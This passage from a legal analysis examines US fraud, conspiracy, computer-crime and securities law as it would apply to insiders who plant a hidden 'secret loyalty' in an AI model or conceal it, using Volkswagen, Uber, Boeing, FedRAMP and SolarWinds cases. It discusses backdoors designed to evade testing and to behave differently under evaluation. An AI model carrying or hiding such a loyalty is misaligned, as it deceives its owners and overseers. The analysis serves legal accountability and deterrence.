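If the compliance team never asks about the training data, the engineer may be able to let the signer go ahead without lying to anyone. A charge of concealment then depends on whether anyone had a legal duty to tell the agency.

The main authority on that duty is the case of David Safavian, chief of staff at the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing. Before a golf trip to Scotland in 2002 with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, he asked the agency's ethics office whether he could accept the flight, but did not mention that he had been helping Abramoff with information about two of the agency's properties. He also failed to mention this when an investigator interviewed him about the trip. A jury convicted him of concealment for both omissions.

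Judge Randolph (2008), in *United States v. Safavian*, reversed those convictions. The government had relied on general ethical principles for federal employees, including one that they should disclose fraud and corruption. Randolph held that a criminal duty must come from specific requirements to disclose specific information, because people are entitled to fair warning of what is a crime. He also held that someone who starts answering an official's questions does not have to volunteer every relevant fact. The concealment must also involve a "trick, scheme, or device", which means more than leaving something out.

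A developer's code of conduct might tell staff to report anything suspicious. After *Safavian*, an engineer who ignores that instruction has probably not committed the concealment offence, because the code is even further from a specific federal requirement than the principles the court found insufficient in that case. The company can still dismiss the engineer.

Even when an engineer has no duty to disclose, prosecutors can rely on the company's duty. In *United States v. Heyman* (2d Cir. 1986), the defendant was an account executive at the brokerage Merrill Lynch. The firm had to report certain cash transactions, and its cashier's department did the reporting, so the government conceded that Heyman himself had no duty to file. The court held that section 2(b) could still make him liable. An engineer at an AI company is in much the same position, because a compliance team deals with the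 government.

In *United States v. Sullivan*, an obstruction case against Uber's former security chief, McKeown (2025) applied the same principle in California. A defendant need not have a duty to disclose if he causes someone who does have one to stay silent. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

The engineer's liability can therefore depend on how the agency words the company's duty. A regulation might require the company to disclose any tampering it *knows* about. If the engineer hid the tampering well, the company may not know about it, and it is then hard to say that the engineer caused the company to break the rule. Prosecutors might argue that the engineer's knowledge counts as the company's, but courts are reluctant to treat a company as knowing what an employee hid in order to harm it. A duty to list every dataset used in training would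 avoid this problem, because a list that omits one is incomplete whether or not the compliance team knows about the omission.

### When two or more people agree

Conspiracy, under section 371 of the criminal code, requires at least two people to agree to commit a federal offence or to defraud the United States, and at least one of them to take a step towards carrying out the agreement. The maximum sentence is generally five years. In *Curran*, Weis described the offence as an agreement to commit an unlawful act, combined with the intent to commit the underlying crime.

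A conspiracy requires a second person who agrees to the plan. An engineer who works alone and deceives the signer is not in one, because the signer has agreed to nothing. The same is presumably true of an engineer who gets an AI system to do the difficult research. Of the five kinds of implanter, the group of senior staff is the most exposed to a conspiracy charge. An infiltrator who takes orders from an intelligence officer is also exposed if the plan includes deceiving the agency. So is a chief executive who persuades an engineer to do the training.

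A conspiracy charge has practical advantages over section 2(b). The crime is complete once the participants have agreed and one of them has acted, so prosecutors can bring the charge even if the company never submits the false answer. The participants can also testify against each other, and plea bargains give them a reason to do so.

The time limit on charges may be a problem when people join or leave the group. Prosecutors charged Curran only days before the five-year limit expired. Some of his alleged agreements with other people were more than five years old, and Weis noted that the charge would fail unless the more recent acts had furthered those agreements. He thought the new jury might have to decide whether there had been one conspiracy or several. The same question could arise if two engineers planted a loyalty in 2027 and different people discovered it and covered it up in 2033.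 If the cover-up was a new conspiracy, prosecutors could be too late to charge the original one.

### The engineer behind the $40 million answer

Suppose that before the sale, the compliance team asks the engineer who implanted the loyalty to list the datasets used in the last stage of training and say who reviewed them. The engineer leaves one dataset off the list and falsely writes that a colleague reviewed all the others. The chief information security officer relies on these answers and tells the agency that no undisclosed party can steer the model.

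To convict the engineer under sections 1001 and 2(b), prosecutors would have to prove that:

1. The security chief's answer to the agency was false.
2. The answer was material and concerned a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction.
3. The engineer knew that the company's answer would be false.
4. The engineer intentionally caused the security chief to give it.
5. The engineer knew that doing this was unlawful, though not necessarily which law it broke.

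If the charge were concealment, prosecutors would also have to prove that the company or the engineer had a specific duty to disclose the missing fact, and that the engineer hid it by a trick, scheme or device. They would not have to prove that the security chief did anything wrong, and an honest security chief would probably be their best witness.

The engineer's two lies make the fourth element fairly easy to prove. It would be much harder to prove if the compliance team had asked nothing. The planted loyalty would still have made the company's answer false, but the security chief might have written the same words if the engineer had never joined the company. In *Hsia*, by contrast, the false names on the cheques were the names that went into the reports. Prosecutors could argue that the engineer designed the loyalty to survive testing so that the company would keep vouching for the model.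 That theory is plausible, but it requires a broader reading of "causes" than the election cases do.

Prosecutors still cannot prove the first element unless the loyalty is found. The lie about the review is easier to expose, since investigators can ask the colleague. If the security chief had repeated it to the agency, by writing that a second person reviews every dataset, prosecutors could charge the engineer with causing that false statement instead. A detailed answer from the company puts the engineer at greater legal risk than a broad one, because it is more likely to contain something the engineer said.

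The engineer might reply that people who train models use "reviewed" to include an automated scan. *Safavian* gives this argument some support. Safavian had said that Abramoff had no "business" with the agency, and he wanted an expert to testify that people who work in government contracting use the word only once a contract exists. The appeals court held that the trial judge should have allowed the testimony because the jury had to decide what Safavian meant. An agency can address this in advance by defining its terms on the form.

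### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is the closest precedent for software that behaves well while someone is checking it. American law requires a carmaker to show the Environmental Protection Agency that a new model meets emissions limits before selling it. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official test conditions and reduced emissions during the test. On the road, the same cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The company sold about half a million of these cars in the United States.

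James Liang was one of the engineers who built the system. In his guilty plea in September 2016, he admitted that he and his colleagues had started designing a new diesel engine in 2006, realised that it could not meet American emissions limits and still attract customers, and used software that could recognise an emissions test. He moved to the United States in 2008 and helped with the launch and certification of the cars. When regulators began asking why the cars emitted so much more on the road than in tests, he helped the company keep deceiving them.

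Liang pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act. In August 2017 a federal judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000. Prosecutors had asked for three years and a much smaller fine.

Oliver Schmidt ran Volkswagen's environment and engineering office in Michigan, which dealt with American regulators, and his part in the fraud was to hide the software from them. He admitted that in the summer of 2015 he and other employees had discussed how to answer the regulators' questions without revealing the software. He pleaded guilty to the same kind of conspiracy and to a violation of the Clean Air Act. In December 2017 the same judge sentenced him to seven years in prison, the maximum for the two counts, and fined him $400,000.

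Schmidt, who misled the regulators, received about twice the sentence of Liang, who helped build the software. The comparison is imperfect because Liang pleaded guilty early and cooperated, and Schmidt was more senior. But both men's crimes lay in deceiving people. Prosecutors did not need a law against writing software that behaves differently during a test, because the company had to certify the cars and the engineers wrote the software to get them through certification. That purpose makes it easy to show that they intended the false statements. Someone who implants a secret loyalty may have a different purpose, and may see the company's security claims as a nuisance or never think about them.

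Volkswagen's software was also easier to expose than a secret loyalty would be. Researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars with measuring equipment on board and found emissions many times the legal limit. They knew what to measure and did not need Volkswagen's help or its source code. Someone testing a model for a secret loyalty may not know which person or group to ask it about. The Volkswagen fraud involved many people, which gave prosecutors a conspiracy to charge and witnesses to question.

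Most of the people involved were in Germany, which does not generally extradite its citizens to the United States. American prosecutors charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018 but could not bring him to trial. On 26 May 2025, after a trial of nearly four years, the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison and a former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. The judgment was not yet final, since the defendants could still appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court.

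### The Boeing pilot

Prosecutors lost a seemingly similar case against Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 MAX. Forkner dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decides how much training pilots need for a new aircraft. The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres but later extended it to much lower speeds. Unaware of the change, the FAA group agreed to leave MCAS out of its training report. MCAS later contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

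In October 2021 a grand jury in Texas charged Forkner with fraud. According to the indictment, he had discovered the change in a flight simulator in November 2016 and kept it from the FAA so that airlines would not have to pay for expensive training. The best-known evidence was a message he sent a colleague that evening, saying he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Before the trial, the judge dismissed two counts about aircraft parts, leaving four counts of wire fraud that alleged a scheme to obtain money from airlines.

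The defence argued that Boeing's engineers had never told Forkner about the change, and that he passed on what he believed to be true. His lawyers said the message was a complaint about a simulator that was behaving oddly, and that Boeing and the FAA had made him a scapegoat. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him on all four counts after less than two hours of deliberation.

Juries do not give reasons, so we cannot tell from the verdict which of these arguments worked. The defence in effect described Forkner as an innocent intermediary who spoke to the regulator while the people who understood the software were elsewhere in the company. The word "unknowingly" helped, since it suggested that any earlier false statement had been an honest mistake. Prosecutors then had to prove what he understood after that evening and that he kept quiet in order to deceive.

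Liang and Schmidt both pleaded guilty, so no jury decided their cases. In a large company, knowledge of a product is spread over many people, and each can say that another group was responsible for passing it on. An engineer accused of hiding a loyalty could try the same defence, perhaps by saying that the data team chose the dataset. That would be less convincing from the person who trained the model than from someone who only described it to a regulator.

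### Punishing the code itself

The case against Davis Lu depended on harmful code he planted on his employer's network, not on a false statement. Lu was a software developer for a company headquartered in Ohio. He began planting the code after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and his access to the company's systems. Some of the code crashed servers and stopped colleagues from logging in. Another piece, which prosecutors called a "kill switch", would lock out every user if the company disabled Lu's account. It took effect in September 2019, when the company put him on leave, and locked out thousands of employees around the world.

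A jury in Cleveland convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, an offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In August 2025 the judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release. Prosecutors had to connect the code to Lu and show that he meant to cause the damage, but they did not have to identify a signer or a regulator, or show that he had told anyone anything. His internet searches for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly helped their case.

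Like a secret loyalty, Lu's code was hidden, deliberate and dormant until triggered. The harms are less alike, because everyone at the company could tell they were locked out, while a model with a secret loyalty may keep working perfectly well for almost all its users.

### Authorised to train the model

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains several offences, which differ in how they treat insiders. The best known covers people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed their authorised access, and obtain information from it. McKeown explains that the hackers in the Uber case were a typical example because they used stolen credentials to get into private servers. Unlike those hackers, an engineer who trains models has their own credentials.

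That offence probably does not cover such an engineer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, although not for that purpose. The offence depends on which parts of a system a person may enter, so a bad motive does not make permitted access criminal.

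The company also cannot withdraw its permission retrospectively. McKeown held in *Sullivan* that authorisation depends on whether the person had permission at the moment of access. Uber had tried to approve the hackers' access after the fact by having them sign an agreement that described the theft as research, and the court rejected this. McKeown observed that the opposite rule would also let a company cancel a researcher's permission afterwards and make a criminal of someone who had acted properly. An engineer who was authorised on the day of the training run therefore remains authorised for that run, whatever the company later learns. An infiltrator with a stolen password has no authorisation at the moment of access, and neither does an engineer who borrows a colleague's account to avoid leaving a record.

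The offence that Lu committed is more promising. It applies to someone who knowingly transmits a program, code or command and, as a result, intentionally causes *damage* without authorisation. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a systems administrator had deleted his employer's backups and disabled other systems before resigning. He argued that he could not be guilty because his job gave him full access and included deleting files. The federal appeals court in New Orleans upheld his conviction because his employer had not permitted the damage. Similarly, an employer that lets an engineer train its models has not agreed to let that engineer make one loyal to a foreign government.

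It remains uncertain whether a secret loyalty counts as damage under the Act, which defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The model is still available, so prosecutors would have to show that its integrity was impaired. They could argue that a model which secretly serves someone else is impaired in the way that matters most to its owner. The defence could reply that the engineer altered nothing that already existed, because an ordinary training run produced a new model that does everything the company tested it for. The prosecution's argument seems stronger, especially if the engineer corrupted an existing dataset or changed a finished model, but Banerjee and Aarne knew of no court that had decided the point.

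If a loyalty does count as damage, prosecutors should have little trouble charging a felony. They could, among other options, show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, and the Act counts the reasonable cost of investigating the damage and restoring the system. Retraining a large model costs far more than that. The maximum sentence would generally be ten years, twice the usual maximum for a false statement.

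The Act fits an owner or chief executive less well. Lu and the administrator in *Thomas* both acted against the wishes of the people who ran their companies, whereas a chief executive helps decide what the company permits. Prosecutors could argue that the authority to run a company does not include sabotaging its products for private benefit, and a board that knew nothing of the loyalty would probably agree. Because a sole owner has no employer or board to betray, prosecutors would have to treat the customer agency as the victim and show that the model damaged the agency's own computers or data after it was installed.

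## The criminal cases against Danielle Hillmer and Joe Sullivan

Two criminal cases are more like a case about a false claim about an AI system than the car, aircraft and election cases are, because both concern what a company told the government about its computer security. Prosecutors accuse Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a government contractor, of lying to get a security authorisation for a cloud platform. She has pleaded not guilty. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation by covering up a data breach. Prosecutors did not allege in either case that the defendant made a product insecure on purpose.

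### How FedRAMP assessment works

A company that wants to hold federal data in its cloud service needs a FedRAMP authorisation. The three levels of authorisation, Low, Moderate and High, depend on how sensitive the data is. Each level has its own list of *security controls*, or specific safeguards, such as making staff log in with a physical key as well as a password. The company writes a security plan describing how far it has put each control in place, and an approved outside firm checks this. *United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia) describes three stages at which these firms assess a service. The company must keep monitoring its controls and reporting on them after authorisation. The Defense Department has a separate process with its own "impact levels".

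Once a service has an authorisation, other agencies can rely on it instead of repeating the review, so one false security plan can mislead many agencies.

The outside assessors are independent in principle, but the company under assessment hires and pays them. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share privately any criticism they were unwilling to put in their official reports. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, two firms, Coalfire and Kratos, did so in 2020 because they could not get enough information from Microsoft about one of its cloud services. Kratos says it stands by its official assessment. Although FedRAMP's own reviewers were not confident they could judge the service's security, FedRAMP eventually authorised it, largely because much of the government was already using it. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation.

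Hillmer's lawyers could use both these weaknesses. Prosecutors treat the assessors as federal auditors, but the defence may argue that the audit-obstruction law does not cover a firm paid by the vendor. The defence could also argue that the controls missing from Hillmer's platform were not material, because FedRAMP tolerated gaps elsewhere. That argument seems weaker, because FedRAMP knew that Microsoft's documents were incomplete, whereas prosecutors say Hillmer told the government that her platform's controls were fully in place.

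### What prosecutors say Hillmer did

A federal grand jury in Washington indicted Hillmer on 9 December 2025 on two counts of wire fraud, one of major fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. The indictment does not name her employer, but reporters identified it as Accenture's federal business from what appears to be her LinkedIn profile. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which says it brought the matter to the government. Hillmer denies the charges, and the rest of this account gives the prosecution's version.

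From about 2017 to 2022, the company sold federal agencies a cloud platform that it marketed as secure. Hillmer oversaw its security assessments, authorisations and monitoring. In about November 2018, the Army gave the company a five-year contract for a payroll, pension and benefits system, on the condition that the company obtain a Defense Department authorisation at Impact Level 4.

The alleged fraud began in March 2020, when a request to make a significant change to the platform misstated the status of more than 100 controls. A colleague, whom prosecutors call Employee 2, repeatedly warned Hillmer that the platform did not meet the requirements. In June, Kratos, an outside firm that had assessed the security documents, told her that more than 100 controls and readiness requirements were unmet and that the platform was not ready to move up to FedRAMP High. A month later, Hillmer approved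 a submission to the government's auditors, according to Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform's security*. Kratos was also one of the two outside firms that later featured in ProPublica's account of the Microsoft review.

The wire-fraud counts rest on two sets of documents that the company submitted in December 2020 and May 2021. The security plans in those documents listed several controls as "fully implemented", including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. According to the Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025), Hillmer also told others to hide the true state of the system from assessors during tests and demonstrations.

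Hogan Lovells' *DOJ brings individual criminal charges for FedRAMP fraud* reports that the platform received a provisional FedRAMP High authorisation in July 2021. That month a colleague wrote to Hillmer that they had "dodged" the "bullet" on multi-factor authentication for now but were still at risk. She replied with a fingers-crossed emoji, according to FedScoop's *DOJ says government contractor misled agencies about platform's FedRAMP compliance*. In August and September, presentations sent to assessors and Army officials used old diagrams that misrepresented the platform's technology.

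The law firm WSGR says the contracts involved were worth about $250 million, across six agencies that used the platform or planned to. Another firm, Alston & Bird, says the Army's share was more than $29 million. Prosecutors say Hillmer herself stood to gain her salary and bonuses.

Every count also cites section 2(a) of the criminal code, which covers helping someone else to commit a crime, so prosecutors do not have to show that Hillmer wrote or sent every document herself. Section 2(b), unlike section 2(a), can apply even if nobody else committed the offence, and courts in the western states treat it as part of every federal indictment whether or not prosecutors cite it. That could matter here because some of the allegedly false statements are in assessment reports, which the assessors normally write, and the assessors were innocent if Hillmer deceived them.

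### The argument over a list of false statements

Hillmer's lawyers say they cannot prepare a proper defence without knowing exactly which statements prosecutors consider false. In February 2026 they asked the court to order a *bill of particulars*, a document in which prosecutors spell out the details of an indictment. The motion contained 38 requests, which the defence narrowed at a hearing in April to a list of the allegedly false statements and the names of the people who allegedly made them at Hillmer's direction.

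Prosecutors had already refused to provide a formal bill, but they had sent the defence a letter with an index of key documents. It also identified five families of controls that the alleged lies concerned:

- identification and authentication, including physical keys for logging in
- access control, including the automatic creation of accounts and the management of privileges
- audit and accountability, including the central collection of logs
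- system and information integrity, including continuous monitoring and real-time alerts
- incident response

The defence replied that these families contain about 67 controls and that prosecutors had not promised to keep to them. Prosecutors had also handed over more than 17 million pages of evidence.

Judge Loren AliKhan denied the motion on 17 June 2026. A bill of particulars protects a defendant from surprise at trial, but a defendant cannot use one to preview the prosecution's case, and AliKhan thought a list of every control would provide such a preview. Prosecutors had already named the documents and the people involved, and had produced more than 30 reports of witness interviews. Kratos's work and the company's own spreadsheets recorded which controls were missing. AliKhan contrasted this with *United States v. Trie* (1998), in which prosecutors had attributed 45 pages of false statements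 to 175 people. She accepted that 17 million pages was a lot, but thought early disclosure of the trial exhibits would deal with any remaining risk of surprise.

The ruling still leaves the defence with a difficult job. A control can be partly in place, for example if administrators need a physical key to log in but other staff do not. Whether it was false to call that control "fully implemented" may depend on how the control is worded and what Hillmer knew about it, and her lawyers may have to prepare that argument dozens of times. AliKhan was not asked to decide whether any statement was false, and the opinion gives no trial date.

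### What Sullivan hid from the Federal Trade Commission

In 2014 a hacker found a login key for Uber's cloud storage in publicly posted code and used it to download information about tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, began investigating Uber's security and what the company had said about it. Uber hired Sullivan in 2015. He gave FTC staff a presentation on Uber's security, testified on topics including encryption, and supervised at least two of the company's official statements to the agency.

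In October 2016, hackers broke into Uber again by almost the same method. According to McKeown's *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), they took the unencrypted names and licence numbers of some 600,000 people. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* adds that they took the personal details of 57 million customers. Sullivan's team knew that he had just testified on the subject and that the FTC would react badly to news of the breach. Sullivan said, "We can't let this get out," according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026).

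Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outside researchers for reporting security flaws. In return, they agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research. Sullivan helped draft the agreement and told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He falsely told other employees that he had informed the general counsel. He then approved new statements assuring the FTC that the data Uber stored in the cloud was encrypted.

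Uber appointed a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in 2017. Sullivan told him about the breach but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

### Conviction, probation and appeal

The Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* (2024) describes Sullivan's case as the first in which the government criminally charged a corporate official over his or her handling of a hack. Prosecutors charged Sullivan with obstructing an agency proceeding, three counts of wire fraud, and misprision of a felony, which means knowingly concealing someone else's serious crime. They dropped the wire-fraud counts before trial, and the jury convicted him on the other two.

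Sullivan could have gone to prison for up to eight years, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation. Baker Botts' *Ninth Circuit Upholds Conviction of Former Uber Security Chief Joseph Sullivan* notes that he also received 200 hours of community service. The judge warned that the next defendant in a similar case would go to prison, even one with "the character of Pope Francis".

On appeal, Sullivan argued that the judge should have told the jury to look for a "nexus", or link, between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. The appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025, reasoning that the instructions already implied a link because there was only one investigation, Sullivan knew about it, and the jury had to find that he intended to obstruct it. The court refused a rehearing that November, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2026. During the appeal,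 however, the government conceded that the obstruction law does require a nexus, and it expects some future juries to receive more specific instructions on this.

The obstruction charge requires a pending agency proceeding that the defendant knows about. Someone who hides an AI model's secret loyalty from a customer before any agency investigates probably does not commit this offence, because an ordinary sales questionnaire is unlikely to count as a proceeding. Once an agency starts to investigate the model, anyone who helps prepare the company's answers is in much the same position as Sullivan.

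Misprision could apply to a manager who discovers a colleague's implant and covers it up. Prosecutors would first have to prove that the colleague had completed a felony, either by planting the loyalty or by causing a false statement about it. They would also have to prove that the manager knew the offence was punishable by more than a year in prison. That knowledge was unusually easy to prove in Sullivan's case because he had been a federal prosecutor in a computer-hacking unit and had signed a plea agreement in a hacking case that stated a five-year maximum. Few engineering managers have left similar evidence.

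### How prosecutors prove knowledge

The cases against Hillmer and Sullivan both concern information that other people gave the government. Prosecutors say that Hillmer submitted some documents herself and caused other people to submit the rest. Sullivan had spoken to the FTC in person, but the false statements after the second breach were Uber's, and he approved them. Both were responsible for their company's account of its security and senior enough to influence what other people told the government.

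Unlike the evidence of Sullivan's knowledge, the evidence of Hillmer's consists mainly of warnings. These show what people told her, but prosecutors also have to prove that she believed it, or at least knew that the later statements were false. She might say that Employee 2 was too cautious, or that staff fixed the problems between the June warning and the December submission. Kratos's findings are harder to explain away than a colleague's general worries, because they identify specific controls that prosecutors can compare with the later security plans. The company's spreadsheets may show whether those controls were still missing in December. The emoji is weaker evidence, because it suggests that she knew about the problem with multi-factor authentication but does not show that she knew what a particular document said about it.

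Sullivan knew about the breach, so much of the argument was about how he understood it. He claimed to have believed that the non-disclosure agreement retroactively made the hackers' access lawful, but his efforts to hide the breach became some of the best evidence against him. McKeown pointed out that an honest agreement would have mentioned that the hackers had downloaded Uber's data. A year later, Sullivan still called them "unauthorized" in an email to the new chief executive.

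WSGR advises contractors that internal dissent and outside reports can become key exhibits. Some managers may conclude that staff should raise security problems by phone, which would deprive prosecutors of documents. But an instruction not to put a particular problem in writing is evidence that the manager knew about it. Hogan Lovells expects that the threat of prosecution may also lead some employees to report problems to avoid being blamed themselves. An engineer who has sent a clear written warning is in a better position than one who only mentioned the problem in conversation.

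Both cases have been slow. Prosecutors charged Sullivan in 2020, nearly four years after the breach. The jury reached its verdict in 2022, and his appeals ended almost ten years after the breach. Hillmer was indicted four years after her alleged scheme ended, even though the Justice Department was already investigating by 2023. The indictment also came five years after the December 2020 submission, which suggests prosecutors were close to the usual time limit for the first wire-fraud count.

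Delay could be more harmful in a case about an AI model. Prosecutors can still read a security plan from 2020, but a developer may replace a model within months. Unless someone keeps the old weights and training data, an expert witness may have nothing to test by trial.

### When no checklist records the behaviour

In both cases the government's claim depended on facts that staff could check, such as whether the platform required a second proof of identity and whether Uber's data was encrypted. A developer is unlikely to keep a spreadsheet that records a model's secret loyalties. If a chief information security officer tells an agency that no undisclosed party can steer a model, prosecutors will therefore need other evidence that the officer knew this was false.

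A specific warning would help. If an engineer writes to the security chief that the model "seems off" when it discusses a certain foreign supplier, the chief could reasonably take this for one of the many oddities that models have. Suppose the engineer instead writes that the model inserted the same security flaw in 30 of 40 programs written for that supplier's competitors and in none of 40 written for other companies. The engineer adds that the behaviour began after someone added an unexplained dataset, and attaches the test. The chief then has a finding that another engineer can reproduce, much as Hillmer allegedly had Kratos's list of missing controls.

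Even that might not be enough, because the chief could claim to have thought that the behaviour was an accident of training, as xAI said of Grok's habit of consulting Elon Musk's views. A model's answers can favour a company even if nobody there can steer the model. The prosecution would have to show that the chief knew, or consciously avoided confirming, that somebody had planted the behaviour.

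A narrow, factual question would help here too. If the agency asked whether anyone had reported unexplained behaviour that favoured a particular person, company or government, a chief who had read the engineer's message could not honestly answer no. The question would be less useful if an engineer had planted a loyalty and told nobody, because the company could then truthfully answer no.

The chief's actions after the warning might be more revealing than the warning itself. In one version, the chief invites an outside firm to test the model but removes the foreign supplier and its competitors from the list of permitted topics. The chief would have difficulty explaining that choice without admitting some knowledge of what the firm would find. An instruction to keep the supplier out of a demonstration for the agency would resemble the coaching that prosecutors allege in Hillmer's case. Paying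 the engineer to stay silent would be closer to what Sullivan did.

Different records would matter if the defendant were the engineer who planted the loyalty. The engineer would probably want to check that the loyalty worked and that the company's usual tests missed it. Those checks might leave prompts and results on the company's computers, and an innocent person would have little reason to test a trigger nobody else knew about. If an AI system did much of the work of planting the loyalty, the engineer's instructions to that system could be the clearest evidence.

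## The SEC's case against SolarWinds and its security chief

Hillmer and Sullivan both faced charges over what their companies told the government. The SEC can also sue an executive over a security claim that no agency asked for, if the claim misled investors. It first brought such a case against a security chief in October 2023, when it accused Timothy Brown, of the Texas software company SolarWinds, of securities fraud. The case ended two years later without a trial, a penalty or any finding about whether Brown had misled anyone.

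### The attack and the complaint

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that IT departments use to monitor their networks. In December 2020 the company disclosed that attackers had inserted malicious code into Orion's software updates. Customers installed the updates because they came from SolarWinds. According to Holland & Knight's *Settlement Alert* (2025), the attack compromised thousands of organisations, including major government agencies. Most experts attribute the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

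The code secretly served a foreign state from inside Orion, a trusted product that continued to work normally. The SEC's case was about how SolarWinds had described its everyday defences. The SEC did not accuse anyone at the company of planting the code or knowingly shipping it.

That description appeared mainly in a "Security Statement" on the company's website. The statement covered passwords, access controls, secure software development and use of a cybersecurity framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). SolarWinds published it for customers nearly a year before its October 2018 public offering.

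The SEC said that staff described the company's security quite differently among themselves. Its *Amended Complaint* (2024) quotes a presentation in which Brown wrote, in the month of the share sale, that the company's security left its critical assets "in a very vulnerable state". The agency's announcement of the case, *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown*, quotes an engineer's 2018 warning that someone exploiting a weakness in remote access could "basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late".

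The SEC sued the company and Brown together. It had never before brought a cybersecurity case against an individual CISO (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, *SolarWinds Dismissed*, 2025). In earlier cases it had mostly alleged carelessness or poor procedures for reporting incidents, but here it alleged deliberate or reckless fraud.

### Scienter in a securities case

The main securities-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids deceptive schemes and materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. The SEC must prove scienter, for which recklessness is enough. Courts in New York, where the SEC brought this case, define recklessness narrowly. The defendant must have departed extremely from ordinary care, and the danger of misleading investors must have been known or too obvious to miss. A signer who has read two internal reports that contradict the claim may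 well be reckless, but failing to ask for the reports is probably not enough.

The SEC also relied on section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which covers fraud by people selling securities. Parts of that section require only negligence, which makes them much easier to violate than the criminal laws used against Hillmer and Sullivan. The SEC also has to meet only the lower civil burden of proof. But it can obtain only civil remedies, such as fines, repayment of profits and a ban on running a public company. Prison is possible only if the Justice Department separately prosecutes a wilful violation.

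### Why the Security Statement claims survived

SolarWinds and Brown asked the court to dismiss the case before any evidence was exchanged. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims about the Security Statement proceed against both defendants.

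Engelmayer focused on the statement's passages about access controls and passwords. The company had told customers that it gave employees only the access their jobs required, but the SEC alleged that it routinely gave far too many of them administrator rights. The SEC also disputed the company's claim that it enforced strong passwords, citing a software download server with the password "solarwinds123". Both claims described practices that a customer with access to the company's systems could have checked.

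The internal assessments suggested that the public text was false and, because Brown had written or received several of them, that he knew it was. Without them, the SEC might still have shown that SolarWinds had weak passwords, but it would have struggled to show that Brown knew this while the company was saying the opposite.

The defendants argued that investors do not base their decisions on a technical page written for customers. Engelmayer rejected this argument for the time being, because the page was public and part of the "total mix of information". SolarWinds sold software to organisations that cared a great deal about security, so a lie about its own security could matter to investors.

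Brown's link to the page was less clear. The SEC called him its "owner" or "approver", according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, but Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* says he did not draft it. The Supreme Court held in *Janus* (2011) that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it under Rule 10b-5. It added in *Lorenzo* (2019) that someone who knowingly spreads another person's false statement, intending to defraud, can be liable for taking part in a deceptive scheme. A security chief who approves a page and sends it to customers could be liable under one of these rules, while an engineer who answers a question from the page's drafter is much less likely to be.

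### Why the other claims failed

The SEC had also sued over press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which SolarWinds and Brown praised the company's commitment to security. Engelmayer dismissed these claims because the remarks were "puffery", meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. An AI developer's statement that it "takes model integrity extremely seriously" would also be puffery, but a statement that two people approve every change to its training data is specific enough to be false.

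A second group of claims was about the risk warnings in the company's SEC filings. SolarWinds had told investors that its systems were vulnerable to attack, including by nation states. The SEC considered this boilerplate that hid specific problems the company knew about. Engelmayer thought the warning was stark enough and more detail could have helped attackers. He also held that the company did not have to revise the warning after two customers reported suspicious activity involving Orion in 2020.

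The SEC also challenged the company's first report of the attack, filed on Form 8-K, which public companies use to announce major events. The report said that the malicious code could allow an attacker to compromise a customer's systems, but the SEC complained that it didn't disclose that this had already happened to some customers. Engelmayer responded that the company had filed the report only two days after discovering the code, while it was still investigating, and that the SEC was judging it with hindsight. The share price fell by about a quarter in two days, which showed that investors understood the news was serious.

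The SEC's most ambitious claim relied on a law that requires public companies to keep adequate "internal accounting controls", including controls over access to the company's assets. The SEC argued that source code is an asset, so weak cybersecurity broke this law. Engelmayer wrote that this reading would let the agency regulate the padlocks on a company's storage sheds, and he held that the law is about accurate financial records.

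If the SEC had won this argument, it could have penalised an AI developer for poorly securing its training pipeline, even if the developer had said nothing about the pipeline's security. After the ruling, the SEC generally has to show that the developer made a misleading statement. Another judge could disagree, because a district court's opinion does not bind other courts.

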